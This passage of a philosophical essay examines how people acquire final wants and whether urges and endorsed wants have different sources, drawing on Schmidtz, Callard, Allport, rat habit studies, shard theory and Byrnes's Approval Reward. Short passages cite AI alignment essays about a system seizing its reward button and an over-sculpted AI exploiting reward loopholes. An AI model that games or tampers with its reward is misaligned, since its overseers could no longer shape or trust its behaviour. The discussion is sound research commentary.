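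Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so surgery need not be only a means to Kate's having a career. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But she achieved her goal of settling on a career years ago, and she still wants to operate. His own writing is another example. Universities hire people who love to write, and that may have been part of why he cultivated that love. It would be odd to conclude that he can't still want to write after he retires.

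Schmidtz is right that this is logically possible, but how often people's reasons change in this way is, as he says, an empirical question. His account also needs a want to start from. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can't work out what to care about unless they already care about something. Schmidtz largely agrees, but he compares the first wants to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations of a building. Someone might start out just wanting to survive, which is a want she didn't choose. Her will to survive will weaken if she has nothing to live for, so she has a reason to find something. Once she finds it, she also values survival as a means to pursuing it.

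A choice also can't produce the new want by itself. As Schmidtz says, someone who wants a person to love can't get one by an act of will, and has to grow into the commitment step by step. Reasoning can help people predict which ends they will come to want for their own sake. Kate also likes playing jazz guitar, but her friends can't stand her playing, so she can foresee that it will never make her feel competent the way medicine does. But if she had turned out to hate operating, no argument for surgery would have made her love it.

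### Learning to love music

Kate knew roughly what she hoped to get from a career. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, is interested in people who can't yet say what they hope to gain. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) contrasts two changes in her own life. She gave up vegetarianism when visiting relatives in Hungary, where every meal included meat, because she wanted to be a good guest, and she even tried to enjoy the meat. She calls this *self-cultivation*, because a value she already held required the change. But when she started a doctorate in Classics, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She calls this second change *aspiration*, because she translated thousands of pages, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, partly to discover what was good about the subject.

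Another of her aspirants is Bill, who has never liked classical music. He takes a class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a season ticket to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relieve stress or impress anyone. If he said he was doing it for the value of music, he would sound hollow, because he can't yet appreciate that value.

Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that ordinary reasons can't explain what people like Bill do, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying values one already has. She says Bill needs a *proleptic reason*, which anticipates a value he will fully appreciate only later. If she is right, Bill may be reasoning his way towards a final want that isn't based on an older want.

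A sceptic will say that Bill must have liked music a little already, or he wouldn't have bothered. Callard answers that such a weak liking supports him only the way swamp mud supports someone standing in it. That may be true, but it still means he started with some liking for music.

In her book on aspiration, Callard describes a student who has to promise herself chocolates to keep listening to a symphony. Callard says the student acts on a single reason with two faces, one reflecting what appeals to her now and the other the person she is trying to become. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, thinks several ordinary reasons would explain this just as well. He used to hate running so much that he wanted to stop at every moment, but he liked being outside, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He made himself continue, running became easier, and he found he enjoyed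 controlling his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running for itself, having acted only on ordinary reasons that changed along the way.

Katsafanas also thinks the music student can say enough about her goal for ordinary explanations to work. She can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to find out why. He points out that Callard's aspirants always seem to have someone to imitate. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that these aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them.

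Katsafanas has the simpler explanation of what motivates people like Bill to start. Callard could still be right that their older wants don't make so much effort rational, but that is a separate question. Either way, the new want depends heavily on the listening. Bill could be convinced that music is valuable and stay bored by it for years, or a slow movement might unexpectedly move him on the thirtieth evening. An older want, such as admiration for a friend's taste, can keep him listening until then. He can use reasoning to choose what he will experience, but it can't guarantee that he will like it.

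### The banker who misses the sea

People also acquire final wants without trying to. Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that everyone does. He was arguing against the short lists of innate drives popular at the time. William McDougall, for example, attributed enthusiasm for collecting bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport thought adult motives grow out of such instincts but no longer depend on them, just as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed.

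One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker but longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a woman who looks after her unwanted child only because she fears the law and her neighbours' gossip. She comes to love him through looking after him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she won't give him up. Allport called such motives *functionally autonomous*.

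These stories are believable, and they suggest that a motive can outlive its first purpose. But they don't rule out that some other reward keeps it going. The sailor may have gone to sea for the wages and found that he also liked the company and the danger. If people have many innate drives, as Harlow's experiments with monkeys suggest, the sailor may have replaced one reward with others. His longing may also persist because he now works in a bank and no longer spends the cold, wet nights on deck that might end it.

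### Rats that work for food they would refuse

Allport also cited experiments in which hungry rats learned to do something for food and often kept doing it when they were full. In a better test, developed later, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate the food, so they came to dislike it. He then gave them the lever again without food. As *Investigating habits* explains, a rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses automatically should carry on as before. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with a lot of training didn't.

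A habit is not yet a want, though the heavily trained rats look like a simple case of functional autonomy because they were working for food they would have refused. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes habits as behaviour that a situation sets off without the animal having a goal in mind. The test gives no sign that the rats had come to want to press levers, or would have looked for another lever if the first had disappeared. They resemble the woman who is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to.

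Allport had to answer a similar objection from McDougall, who had pointed out that if habits turned into motives, people's most practised skills, such as walking and getting dressed, should motivate them most. Allport conceded that skills stop motivating people once they become automatic. For example, a learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. He said interests like art and science last because nobody ever finishes with them. That is a good observation, but it makes his well-fed rats poor evidence, because they had already mastered their task. It also leaves open the possibility that curiosity, an innate drive, keeps these interests going while there is more to learn.

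Habits are also less permanent than Adams's result suggests. Bouton's team trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,050 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when they had come to dislike the food. In other experiments, about 360 rewarded presses were enough to create a habit. Bouton's rats seem not to have formed one because only half the tones brought food. When every tone did, the rats formed a habit. Bouton thinks animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

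A surprise could reverse the change. When some rats with an established habit unexpectedly got a different kind of food pellet in their home cage just before the test, they pressed the lever less for the food they disliked. Moving rats to a new box had a similar effect. The rats must have remembered all along what the lever was for. Long training also doesn't always create a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol right after having some.

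Researchers have found it hard to create habits in people through practice. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures, including attempts to repeat an earlier experiment in which people seemed to form a habit after three consecutive days of pressing keys for sweets and corn chips. Bouton suggests that the volunteers may have formed habits that something in the procedure then switched off.

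Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of the opposite mistake. If an experiment fails to put people off a reward, they may keep working for it because they still want it, and researchers may mistake this for a habit. Allport's stories are open to the same doubt. In one, a miser who learned thrift when he was poor still hoards money now that he is rich, but he may still be afraid of being poor.

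### When the reward stops

If a learned want always faded once the rewards stopped, it would never be fully independent of them. The simple rule that gave the chimpanzee's token its value also lowers that value when the token can no longer be exchanged for a reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the token's value falls from 1 to 0.5 after one failed exchange, 0.25 after two and about 0.03 after five. Animals also gradually stop working when the rewards stop, which psychologists call *extinction*.

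But extinction doesn't erase what the animal learned. As Bouton explains, rats that have stopped pressing a lever may start again after a break, after some free food or in a different box. They seem to have learned that pressing doesn't work here and now, while still knowing that it once did. So a learned response can survive far more unrewarded presses than the simple rule allows. This doesn't show that the rats care about the lever for its own sake, since they may be pressing it in case food is available again.

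Some learned reactions hardly fade. Allport mentions people who develop a lifelong phobia after one accident. Byrnes offers an explanation in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, drawing on an essay by Scott Alexander. When someone who is terrified of spiders sees a harmless one, her brain predicts alarm, and the prediction sets off the alarm. Her racing heart then seems to confirm the prediction. She could meet thousands of harmless spiders without learning that they are safe, although carefully designed exposure therapy can help.

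Something similar might keep a pleasant want alive. If the banker enjoys daydreaming about the sea, the daydreams might reward his longing even though he never goes there. This would explain how a want can last for decades without being satisfied, but the want would still depend on a reward.

### Goals without any expected pleasure

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in an unrevised draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, that people can form new final goals without expecting anything good to come of them. He sometimes takes a break from writing to play solitaire, decides that the current game will be his last, then finds himself playing another. By then he is bored, doesn't expect to enjoy winning and doesn't dread going back to work. People in the late stages of addiction can similarly pursue a drug they no longer enjoy or expect to enjoy.

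Carruthers thinks this can't be just habit, because people can usually interrupt a habit without distress once they notice it, whereas someone who can't get a drug may become desperate. Someone who usually injects a drug will also snort it if that is the only way to take it, so they want the drug and not just the familiar routine. Addicts can also make elaborate plans, unlike a hiker who feels a sudden urge to run from a bear. Carruthers concludes that a cue, such as the sight of a syringe, can create the goal of taking the drug without the person first imagining taking it and finding the thought attractive. The goal then guides their attention and plans, and they feel frustrated if they can't achieve it.

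His main evidence comes from rats that had been made ill after eating a food but kept working for it until they tasted it again. He argues that they would have stopped earlier if they had been imagining the food and consulting their reaction to it. He thinks people are different, because just thinking about a food that made them ill is enough to disgust them. But that isn't always true, since Dickinson went to buy watermelon even though he had been ill after eating it. Perhaps people also rely on stored values more often than they realise.

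Carruthers also cites an experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham. When volunteers saw a square, they had to judge whether a word was concrete or abstract, and when they saw a diamond, they had to judge whether it had two syllables. Just beforehand, the researchers flashed a shape that the volunteers couldn't consciously see. When this hidden shape was the one for the other task, the volunteers were slower and made more mistakes, as though it had activated the other goal. The experiment suggests that a cue can activate a goal without any expected pleasure. But because the volunteers had already agreed to do both tasks, it doesn't show that a cue can create a new final want.

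Carruthers allows that goals may always depend on earlier learning from reward. The syringe has its effect because the drug used to feel good. The drug's stored value is arguably also a kind of expectation, even if the person doesn't feel it. If his account of addiction is right, people can still pursue something for its own sake after it has stopped giving them pleasure. That would be a problem for psychological hedonism, but not for the view that all wants grow out of innate drives.

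### How closely do wants follow reward?

Even if every want starts with a reward, the reward itself may not be what the person wants. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this point about computer programs in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his example, someone presses a button to reward a system each time it puts litter in a bin. The system is thinking about litter when it gets the reward, so the reward strengthens its tendency to think about litter and pick it up. If it later finds out how the button works, it has no particular motive to seize the button, because it has never been rewarded for thinking of doing so.

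Turner and Quintin Pope applied the same idea to people in what they call *shard theory*. They think a person's values consist of many "shards", tendencies strengthened by past rewards and activated by particular situations. A baby that has tasted sweet juice first learns to grab juice when it sees some. As the baby learns more about the world, the same shard leads it to look for juice in other rooms. The baby wants the juice, not the signal in its brain that trained it to want juice. Shards also influence what a person does, and therefore which rewards shape that person later, so a shard that forms early can help preserve itself.

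Byrnes agrees that people don't simply try to get as much reward as possible, but he puts more weight on the fact that they keep learning. He distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Being told that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes his beliefs but not his desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives him a new desire. People with depression may stop enjoying things they used to love and then stop wanting to do them. Byrnes calls this process *sculpting*. The longer it continues, the more closely a mind's desires match whatever its innate drives reward.

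His essay is mainly about future AI systems, but he draws many examples from people. A mind with over-sculpted desires would exploit every loophole in its rewards, while one with under-sculpted desires would keep whatever wants it happened to acquire early and might not know how to apply them in unfamiliar situations.

Byrnes thinks the brain avoids over-sculpting in some areas by learning only at certain times. He imagines an all-powerful being offering to give his spouse bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody would ever find out. A learner that suffered only when others caught it might learn to accept deals like this. Byrnes would refuse, because the thought of the aliens suffering pains him. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people when they are present and uses what it learned, without revising it, when they are absent.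 If he is right, people can care about strangers who will never do anything for them. Their concern would be autonomous in Allport's sense, although an innate drive would still support it.

One reader objected that for most of history, people lived among slaves and saw them suffer without feeling much compassion. The reader argued that much of morality comes from culture and from reasoning that extends our social instincts, and that people come to feel the conclusions deeply after enough exposure. This is too sweeping as history, but it describes a plausible way for an argument to lead to a final want. The process still relies on instincts that the argument didn't create.

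### Refusing the first cigarette

Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He judges smoking by what he wants now, and he sees the cravings he would develop as just a nuisance. If he wanted as much reward as possible, the pleasure of nicotine would be a reason to start. He can predict that smoking would make him want cigarettes and still not want one now, much as the woman who hates olives can see that loving them would make her rich and still not love them.

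This supports Turner's claim that reward can shape what people want without being what they want. It also shows how much intelligence can influence which final wants a person acquires. For example, Bill goes to concerts because he hopes they will change what he wants, and Byrnes avoids tobacco because he knows it would change what he wants.

People also protect their existing wants in other ways. Byrnes imagines a man who is several years into a campaign for nuclear disarmament when someone offers him a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he would stop campaigning if he took it. Byrnes thinks anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to protect their wants like this, but won't always do so. Many people are glad their desires have changed over the decades, and some deliberately try to change them.

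People can protect themselves from cigarettes fairly easily, because someone who never smokes the first one never finds out how rewarding smoking is. But the campaigner for disarmament can't campaign without finding out how rewarding it is. After ten years without progress, he might stop wanting to do it, even if his arguments were as good as ever.

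## Do urges and reflective preferences come from different sources?

A campaigner for disarmament would probably say that his cause is part of who he is, but few people would say that about their appetite for lunch. One possible explanation is that different parts of the brain produce reflective preferences and urges. The alternative is that innate drives lie behind both, though anyone who takes that view has to explain why the two feel so different.

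### Hawkins's old brain and new brain

Jeff Hawkins defends a popular version of the two-source view in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He calls the neocortex the new brain and the rest the old brain. The old brain keeps the body running and supplies emotions and appetites, while the neocortex builds a model of the world that includes a model of oneself. Hawkins identifies "us" with this model. He thinks we can imagine a better future but are trapped in a body that an ignorant old brain largely controls. He told Guy Kawasaki that the two brains are in a battle, and that the old brain wins when someone holding her breath runs short of oxygen.

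The book also describes the two parts cooperating. Hawkins imagines a conversation in which the old brain says it is hungry and the neocortex answers that there is food in two places, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex describes both calmly, with no preference between them. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that stop the plan to cross the field.

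Byrnes thinks Hawkins contradicts himself. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model "by itself has no goals or values". Byrnes argues that if we are that model, we can't want a better future or plan to thwart the old brain, because a neocortex with no preferences about tigers should have none about freedom either.

Hawkins could reply that the neocortex acquires values under the influence of the old brain and then keeps them, as Allport's banker kept his longing for the sea. The conflict would then be between values people have learned and appetites they feel now. That is reasonable, but both would have begun with the old brain, so Hawkins would have given up the idea that they have different sources.

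The professor Habib described is also a problem for the two-source view. His cortex still worked after his strokes, but he lost both his love of his work and his love of food. If the neocortex produced reflective preferences by itself, his love of his work should have survived better.

### No reptile inside

Many people know the idea of an old and a new brain from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's theory, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in the 1970s. MacLean thought the human brain had evolved in three layers, one after another: a reptilian core, an emotional layer around it, and the neocortex on top. Hawkins told Kawasaki that "reptilian brain" is a misnomer, though he still describes the neocortex as a newer structure on top of more primitive behaviours.

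In 2020, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticised this picture in the paper *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. Living reptiles are not our ancestors, and they have been evolving for as long as we have. Evolution mostly modifies inherited parts, and does not add a new brain on top of an unchanged old one. All vertebrates have the same main brain regions, including a counterpart of the cortex.

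The telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, tends to make up more of the brain in animals that behave more flexibly. Byrnes cites figures of 87 per cent for humans, 79 per cent for chimpanzees, 77 per cent for some parrots, 45 per cent for crocodiles and, even for frogs, 22 per cent.

These facts undermine one argument for the two-source view, that reason must be separate from appetite because it arrived later and only the most advanced animals have it. They don't show that the same part of the brain produces both, since two parts can both be ancient and still do different jobs, as eyes and ears do. Byrnes himself divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, and thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both. His disagreement with Hawkins is about which subsystem produces wants.

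### The case for a single source

According to Byrnes, the hunger striker's love of freedom ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem, just as her hunger does. He asks why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If she says that freedom leads to something else, he asks why she cares about that. Eventually something has to just feel good or bad to her, and he thinks only an innate drive can make it feel that way.

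This is the merchant's chain of whys again, and it still doesn't explain what produced the final want. A Kantian could answer that people have a right to be free and nobody has a duty to iron money, and that the striker understands this. Byrnes would reply that a cortex without a Steering Subsystem could learn only to predict its sensory inputs, and that nobody can derive an "ought" from that. But this reply assumes that the cortex can't respond to reasons, which the Kantian denies.

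Experiments on mice support Byrnes's view more strongly. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues activated a group of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked whatever was nearby, including an inflated glove. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a different group of neurons in the hypothalamus, and males that would normally have attacked pups groomed them instead.

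People are usually proud of caring for the young and ashamed of lashing out. Experiments have found that, in mice at least, both depend on groups of cells in the hypothalamus, which also regulates hunger. People, unlike mice, sometimes go on hunger strike for political freedom, so they may have a further source of wants. But the experiments show that innate drives also supply wants that people are glad to have.

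### A reward for approval

Even if the hunger striker's love of freedom rests on an innate drive, it is hard to see which drive could lead her to starve herself. Byrnes's main candidate is Approval Reward, which he describes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* and in a companion essay from 2025.

Suppose a woman is talking to Zoe, a friend she admires, and each is paying attention to the other. In Byrnes's theory, a hardwired circuit in the woman's brain produces a reward when Zoe seems pleased and a negative reward when Zoe seems displeased. The woman therefore learns to want Zoe to like her and what she does. The circuit responds most strongly to people she sees as important and on her side, so a stranger's frown has much less effect than Zoe's.

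The circuit also responds, more faintly, when she only imagines Zoe's reaction. Imagined praise is less rewarding than real praise, but she can have it whenever she likes. Byrnes guesses that most people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. When someone he respects praises one of his essays, he wants to reread it at once, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He believes pride is often this kind of imagined approval.

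Byrnes then connects approval with the sense of self. In his sense, picturing yourself as someone with an injured knee is a thought about yourself, but feeling pain in your knee is not. Thoughts about yourself tend to come with an idea of how you look to others, so the thought of yourself doing something is attractive mainly when people you admire would approve of it. Byrnes thinks the wants people endorse are, by and large, wants to do things they like to picture themselves doing. If smoking appeals to someone but the thought of himself as a smoker does not, he will experience the want as an urge.

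Byrnes illustrates this with a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone, whoever his friends are. Which of the two he calls an urge depends on those friends. If they love the outdoors and mock bookishness, he will say he missed his walk because he was addicted to a silly book. If they are studious, he will say restlessness kept him from his reading.

The striker may similarly imagine her comrades' pride when she sends the tray back, or their disappointment if she eats. She can want their approval without thinking of herself as seeking it, just as a hungry person can want food without thinking about blood sugar. Byrnes also thinks people have an innate drive to feel sympathy, so the suffering of other prisoners may move her too.

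Approval better explains how a want like hers could spread than how it began. One reader raised a similar problem about people who punish rule-breakers. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody could expect approval for doing it. Byrnes agreed that something else must come first, such as anger at people who make one's life worse. Likewise, someone must have cared about freedom before anyone could win admiration for defending it, perhaps because they hated being locked up or hated whoever locked them up.

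People who defy everyone around them are another difficulty for the theory. Byrnes says that they usually take their norms from elsewhere, such as historical figures or film characters, or have come to admire authenticity itself. That is probably true of many rebels. But if any admired figure can count as the audience, even a fictional one, it is hard to say what endorsed want would count against the theory. To test it properly, researchers would have to find out whose approval people care about before they acquire the want, and then check whether that predicts what they come to endorse.

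Some evidence suggests that people's moral opinions affect which wants they regard as someone's own. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about a man who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on it was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction was part of his true self. If the true self were simply whatever a person believes on reflection, politics should not have made a difference. But these were judgments about someone else, and people may judge their own wants differently.

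### Why plans mostly serve endorsed wants

If both of the hunger striker's wants rest on simple innate drives, Byrnes has to explain why she uses nearly all her foresight to keep fasting and hardly any to get food. He tries to do so in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*.

Byrnes says that any attractive idea makes a person look for ways to bring it about. Someone lying in bed with a train to catch might think about the soft pillow and find reasons to believe that five more minutes would do no harm. She might also think about catching the train and promise herself a coffee at the station. So both wants can lead to planning. But making a deal with oneself requires thinking about oneself, which Byrnes thinks gives the endorsed want an advantage.

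He gives the example of a man trying to give up smoking. The man could drive to his friend Jo's house, where the smell of smoke would overcome his resolve. But to make that plan, he has to picture himself deliberately defeating his own commitment, and he dislikes the picture, so he drops the plan. He might succeed with something simpler. If there were a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag, he could take everything out, grab the cigarette and put everything back before he had thought about himself. Afterwards, he might say that he did it without thinking, even though a plan with three steps takes some thought.

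Byrnes's explanation is better than saying that urges are stupid and reason is clever, because urges clearly can make use of intelligence. But he treats the cigarette in the bag as a minor exception, and there are more serious ones. A secret drinker may hide bottles all over the house and prepare excuses for months, while thinking constantly about how he looks to his family. Byrnes could say that the drinker must endorse drinking while making these plans, since Byrnes allows that someone who makes excuses to stay in bed wants to stay there, at least for the moment. But then people would count as endorsing whatever they plan carefully for, and endorsement could no longer explain the planning.

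Byrnes explains willpower in a similar way. Someone who uses willpower to get out of bed keeps the thought of getting up so firmly in mind that the thought of the pillow can't displace it. This would always work if it were never unpleasant, so Byrnes proposes another innate drive that makes controlling one's attention unpleasant, especially when one is tired. Such a drive would be useful because someone who shuts out all stray thoughts may miss one that matters. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has looked for the brain signal that this drive would need.

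This account of willpower does help with an old puzzle. If people always do what they most want to do, it seems impossible to use willpower against one's strongest want. But if wants get stronger and weaker as attention moves between them, wanting to catch the train can lead someone to keep the pillow out of mind, and so get up, without reason having to supply a separate force.

In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, Byrnes suggests that urges seem to come from outside because people work out what "I" want from the planning that goes on in their heads. A meditator who tries hard not to scratch, and then scratches, concludes that something other than herself was responsible. Similarly, a man who says he is "beset by anger", rather than that he "becomes angry", implies that he is trying to be less angry.

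Byrnes used to think that people disown their urges because it flatters them, but he now doubts this. One reason is the case of an exhausted person who says to hell with being her best self and goes to bed. She regards the decision as her own even though she knows nobody will admire her for it. Her case also fits poorly with Approval Reward, though Byrnes says only that most endorsed wants come from approval, and he accepts that people can like the thought of themselves doing something for other reasons.

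If he is right, the striker's intuition is partly correct. Her endorsed wants and her urges do have different sources, but both come mostly from innate drives rather than from reason. Approval Reward produces most of her endorsed wants, and the other drives produce most of her urges.

Byrnes revised his description of endorsed and unendorsed wants in October 2025, then rewrote it in January 2026 and again in June. Scott Alexander criticised the version Byrnes published in 2021, which did not include Approval Reward.

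### Alexander's objections

The 2021 version was mainly about different ways of thinking about the same act. A man who dislikes the thought of going to the gym may like the thought of being healthy, and "I will go to the gym and so be healthy" may appeal to him just enough to get him there. If it doesn't, he can add that his friends will admire his muscles. Byrnes argued that people search longer for ways to do honourable things, because further thought makes those things more attractive. Someone looking for a way to eat sweets before an appointment soon thinks of broken promises and tight trousers, and stops looking.

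Alexander defended his theory that instinct and conscious reasoning compete to decide what a person does. He pointed out that stimulants make it easier for him to do what he thinks best, while alcohol, tiredness and stress make it harder. This suggested to him that the two kinds of motive come from different sources, and that drugs can strengthen or weaken one of them.

Byrnes replied that drugs and tiredness change how unpleasant it is to concentrate. Homework and resisting temptation take concentration, and exercise takes effort, so a drug that makes concentrating easier will help with all of these. Alcohol may also leave people too muddled to concentrate on anything.

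Both explanations fit what Alexander noticed, but they lead to different predictions about temptations that are themselves hard work. If Byrnes is right, a stimulant should help a student resist lying on the sofa, but it should help less with resisting a difficult computer game, because it would also make the game easier to concentrate on. If Alexander is right, it should help about equally with both. Food would make a poor test, because stimulants also reduce appetite.

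Alexander also thought that hunger seems basically the same as what a lizard or a worm feels, and asked why it wouldn't be a different kind of thing from motives that lizards lack. Byrnes answered that wanting the respect of people you respect is an animal instinct too. Someone who has binged on cake will happily say that her brainstem made her do it, but she would be insulted if someone said the same about something she did that delighted her friends.

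This seems to be Byrnes's best reply, and the mouse experiments support it. The fact that hunger is an ancient drive doesn't rule out other innate wants. But nobody has found the cells that would produce Approval Reward. They would probably be tiny clusters in the hypothalamus, packed among others that do different jobs, and brain scans of living people can't pick out anything so small.

Another of Alexander's objections was that sweets are rewarding at once, whereas going to the gym pays off months later, if ever. Byrnes plausibly replied that imagination makes up for the delay, because a man at the gym can already enjoy the thought of impressing his friends. Alexander also said that the thought of his warm bed is pleasant, while the thought of the gym feels like a grim duty. Byrnes's reply to this was less convincing. He said that anyone who goes to the gym anyway must find something about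 it more appealing. On the broad definition of a want, this is true of everyone who acts, including someone who acts from duty, so it doesn't show whether the appeal came from a drive or from a judgment.

Alexander compared weakness of will to fear of flying. People can know that planes are safe and still be terrified, which looks like a higher system failing to influence a lower one. Byrnes likewise attributed the fear to a part of the brain that conscious thought cannot directly correct, a predictor of danger that is probably in the amygdala. But he assigned the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem, along with the cortex. On his account, some of what reasoning can't control is learned rather than hardwired.

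Alexander's strongest objection came from meditation. When he tries not to scratch an itch, he doesn't seem to be looking for better ways to think about sitting still. Some part of his brain seems to produce a strong urge to scratch, and he has to keep resisting it long after he has run out of new ways to think about sitting still. He added that a long chain of argument supports meditating well, while none supports scratching.

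Byrnes replied that the brainstem detects itches directly, as it does pains and sudden noises, and forces the cortex to attend to them. Sitting still then means holding on to one thought while the itch keeps interrupting it, and that may be all the feeling of effort is. As for the chain of argument, he asked Alexander to imagine that scratching an itch always made his whole body hurt for thirty seconds. Resisting that itch would be the same kind of struggle, even though he would only be trying to avoid pain.

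The imaginary itch does show that people can struggle against an urge without any lofty purpose. But to explain the ordinary itch, Byrnes had to bring in control of attention, which his essay had left out. The meditator is trying to keep control of her attention, not to find a more attractive way to think about sitting still. If he is right about the brainstem, some urges have a built-in hold on attention that the desire for a secure old age never has.

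An itch seizes attention and wanting a pension usually doesn't, but this difference doesn't separate urges in general from endorsed wants. A car alarm or someone shouting your name also seizes attention, and neither is an urge. A smoker's craving is an urge, but it may begin with a passing thought that he could easily have missed.

The best evidence might come from people with psychopathy, who care little about approval. If Approval Reward is the main source of endorsed wants, they should get as hungry as anyone but rarely feel torn between what they want and what they want to want. If considered judgment is a separate source, an intelligent person with psychopathy should still be able to resent his own greed when it spoils his plans. In 2026, Byrnes added that at least some people with psychopathy seem to lack a stable sense of self, which fits the Approval Reward account. Maibom's observation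 that they often look after their own interests badly fits too, since they would get little reward from feeling proud of their self-control, but poor reasoning could also explain it.

### Calm passions and wants about wants

Hume had a one-source view nearly three centuries before Byrnes. He thought that some passions are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Reasoning is also calm, so people mistake these passions for reason. His examples include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, which he regarded as innate instincts. He thought that calm passions can be strong, and said that what people call strength of mind is the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones.

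Hume and Byrnes agree that what resists an appetite is usually another product of human nature, but they disagree about why people fail to recognise this. Hume's explanation, that the resisting motive is calm, doesn't fit the striker very well, because she may be furious with her jailers and still regard the fury as entirely her own. A man who has given up smoking may feel only a mild desire for a cigarette and still wish he didn't. Whether people endorse a want seems to depend less on how calm it is than on what they think of themselves for having it.

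In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt built a theory on the observation that people have wants about their own wants. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his wants he acts on. All three cravings could come from the same chemistry in the same part of the brain, but only the unwilling addict would experience his as an intrusion. A difference in source is therefore not needed to explain why some wants feel foreign.

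The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a want about a want is just one more want. An unwilling addict craves the drug and also wants not to act on the craving, but it isn't obvious why the second want should be any more his own than the first. Frankfurt later said that people identify with a want by committing themselves to it decisively. Byrnes can explain where wants about wants come from, but this doesn't answer Watson's objection. The addict might want to resist his craving because his friends admire him for it, but their admiration doesn't make that want any more his own than the craving is.

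Watson preferred a two-source view, which he traced to Plato. Some of our motives come from judging that things are worth having or doing, and others, such as appetites, arise regardless of what we judge. This version doesn't rely on a division between old and new brains, so the biological evidence from Cesario and colleagues doesn't count against it. But it does depend on the claim that judging something worthwhile can motivate a person by itself, which Hume's followers deny.

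The philosopher Ashley Shaw has a theory of urges that focuses more on what it is like to have one. Shaw distinguishes between the urge, the conscious experience of it, and the capacity a person uses to control it. The experience draws partly on imagined movement, so someone with an itchy face may half feel her hand moving up to it.

This distinction helps explain why the meditator's itch feels so foreign. Someone reading a novel can have the same itch, with the same origin, and scratch it without noticing any conflict. The meditator is also using her capacity for control, so she feels the urge as resistance.

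### Urges that give no reason to act

People who feel an urge usually have at least some reason to satisfy it, such as the taste of cake or the relief of scratching an itch. Watson described cases that seem to be exceptions. A mother whose baby won't stop screaming in the bath may have a sudden urge to drown it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sees nothing good about drowning the baby, not even a small advantage that the disadvantages outweigh.

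Warren Quinn argued in 1993 that a want gives a person a reason to act only when the person sees something good in its object. He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he doesn't expect to enjoy himself or to feel uncomfortable if he leaves the radio alone. Quinn argued that this disposition gives the man no reason at all to turn it on.

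The philosopher Mark Schroeder, who thinks that reasons depend on desires, argued in 2007 that people are bad at noticing very weak reasons. When you say that someone has a reason to do something, listeners assume you mean one worth mentioning, so a true statement about a tiny reason can sound false. On this view, the mother might have a reason so slight that it would be grotesque to mention it. The view is consistent, but it is hard to believe that she should give the urge any weight, and the man with the radios seems to have no reason at all.

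If Watson and Quinn are right, some urges differ from reflective preferences in more than strength, because they move people without giving them any reason to act. Watson's example suggests that both can still have innate sources. The mother's urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath probably comes from an innate aversion to the sound of screaming. Her love for the baby gives her every reason to lift it out. That love is also the kind of want for which the mouse experiments provide the best evidence of an innate drive.

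## How strong are urges, and how far can reasoning control them?

A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath will almost certainly lift it out instead. She controls what she does, but could not stop the urge from arising. So when people ask how far reasoning can control urges, they may be asking whether it can remove an urge, weaken it, or prevent the act without weakening the urge.

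A thirsty hiker who reads that a spring is polluted stops wanting to drink from it, but she is still thirsty. Her thirst may bother her less if she thinks about the path ahead instead of water. She can walk past the spring however thirsty she feels. Most evidence on self-control is about whether people act on an urge, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence about whether people can get rid of their urges.

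### Holding your breath and refusing food

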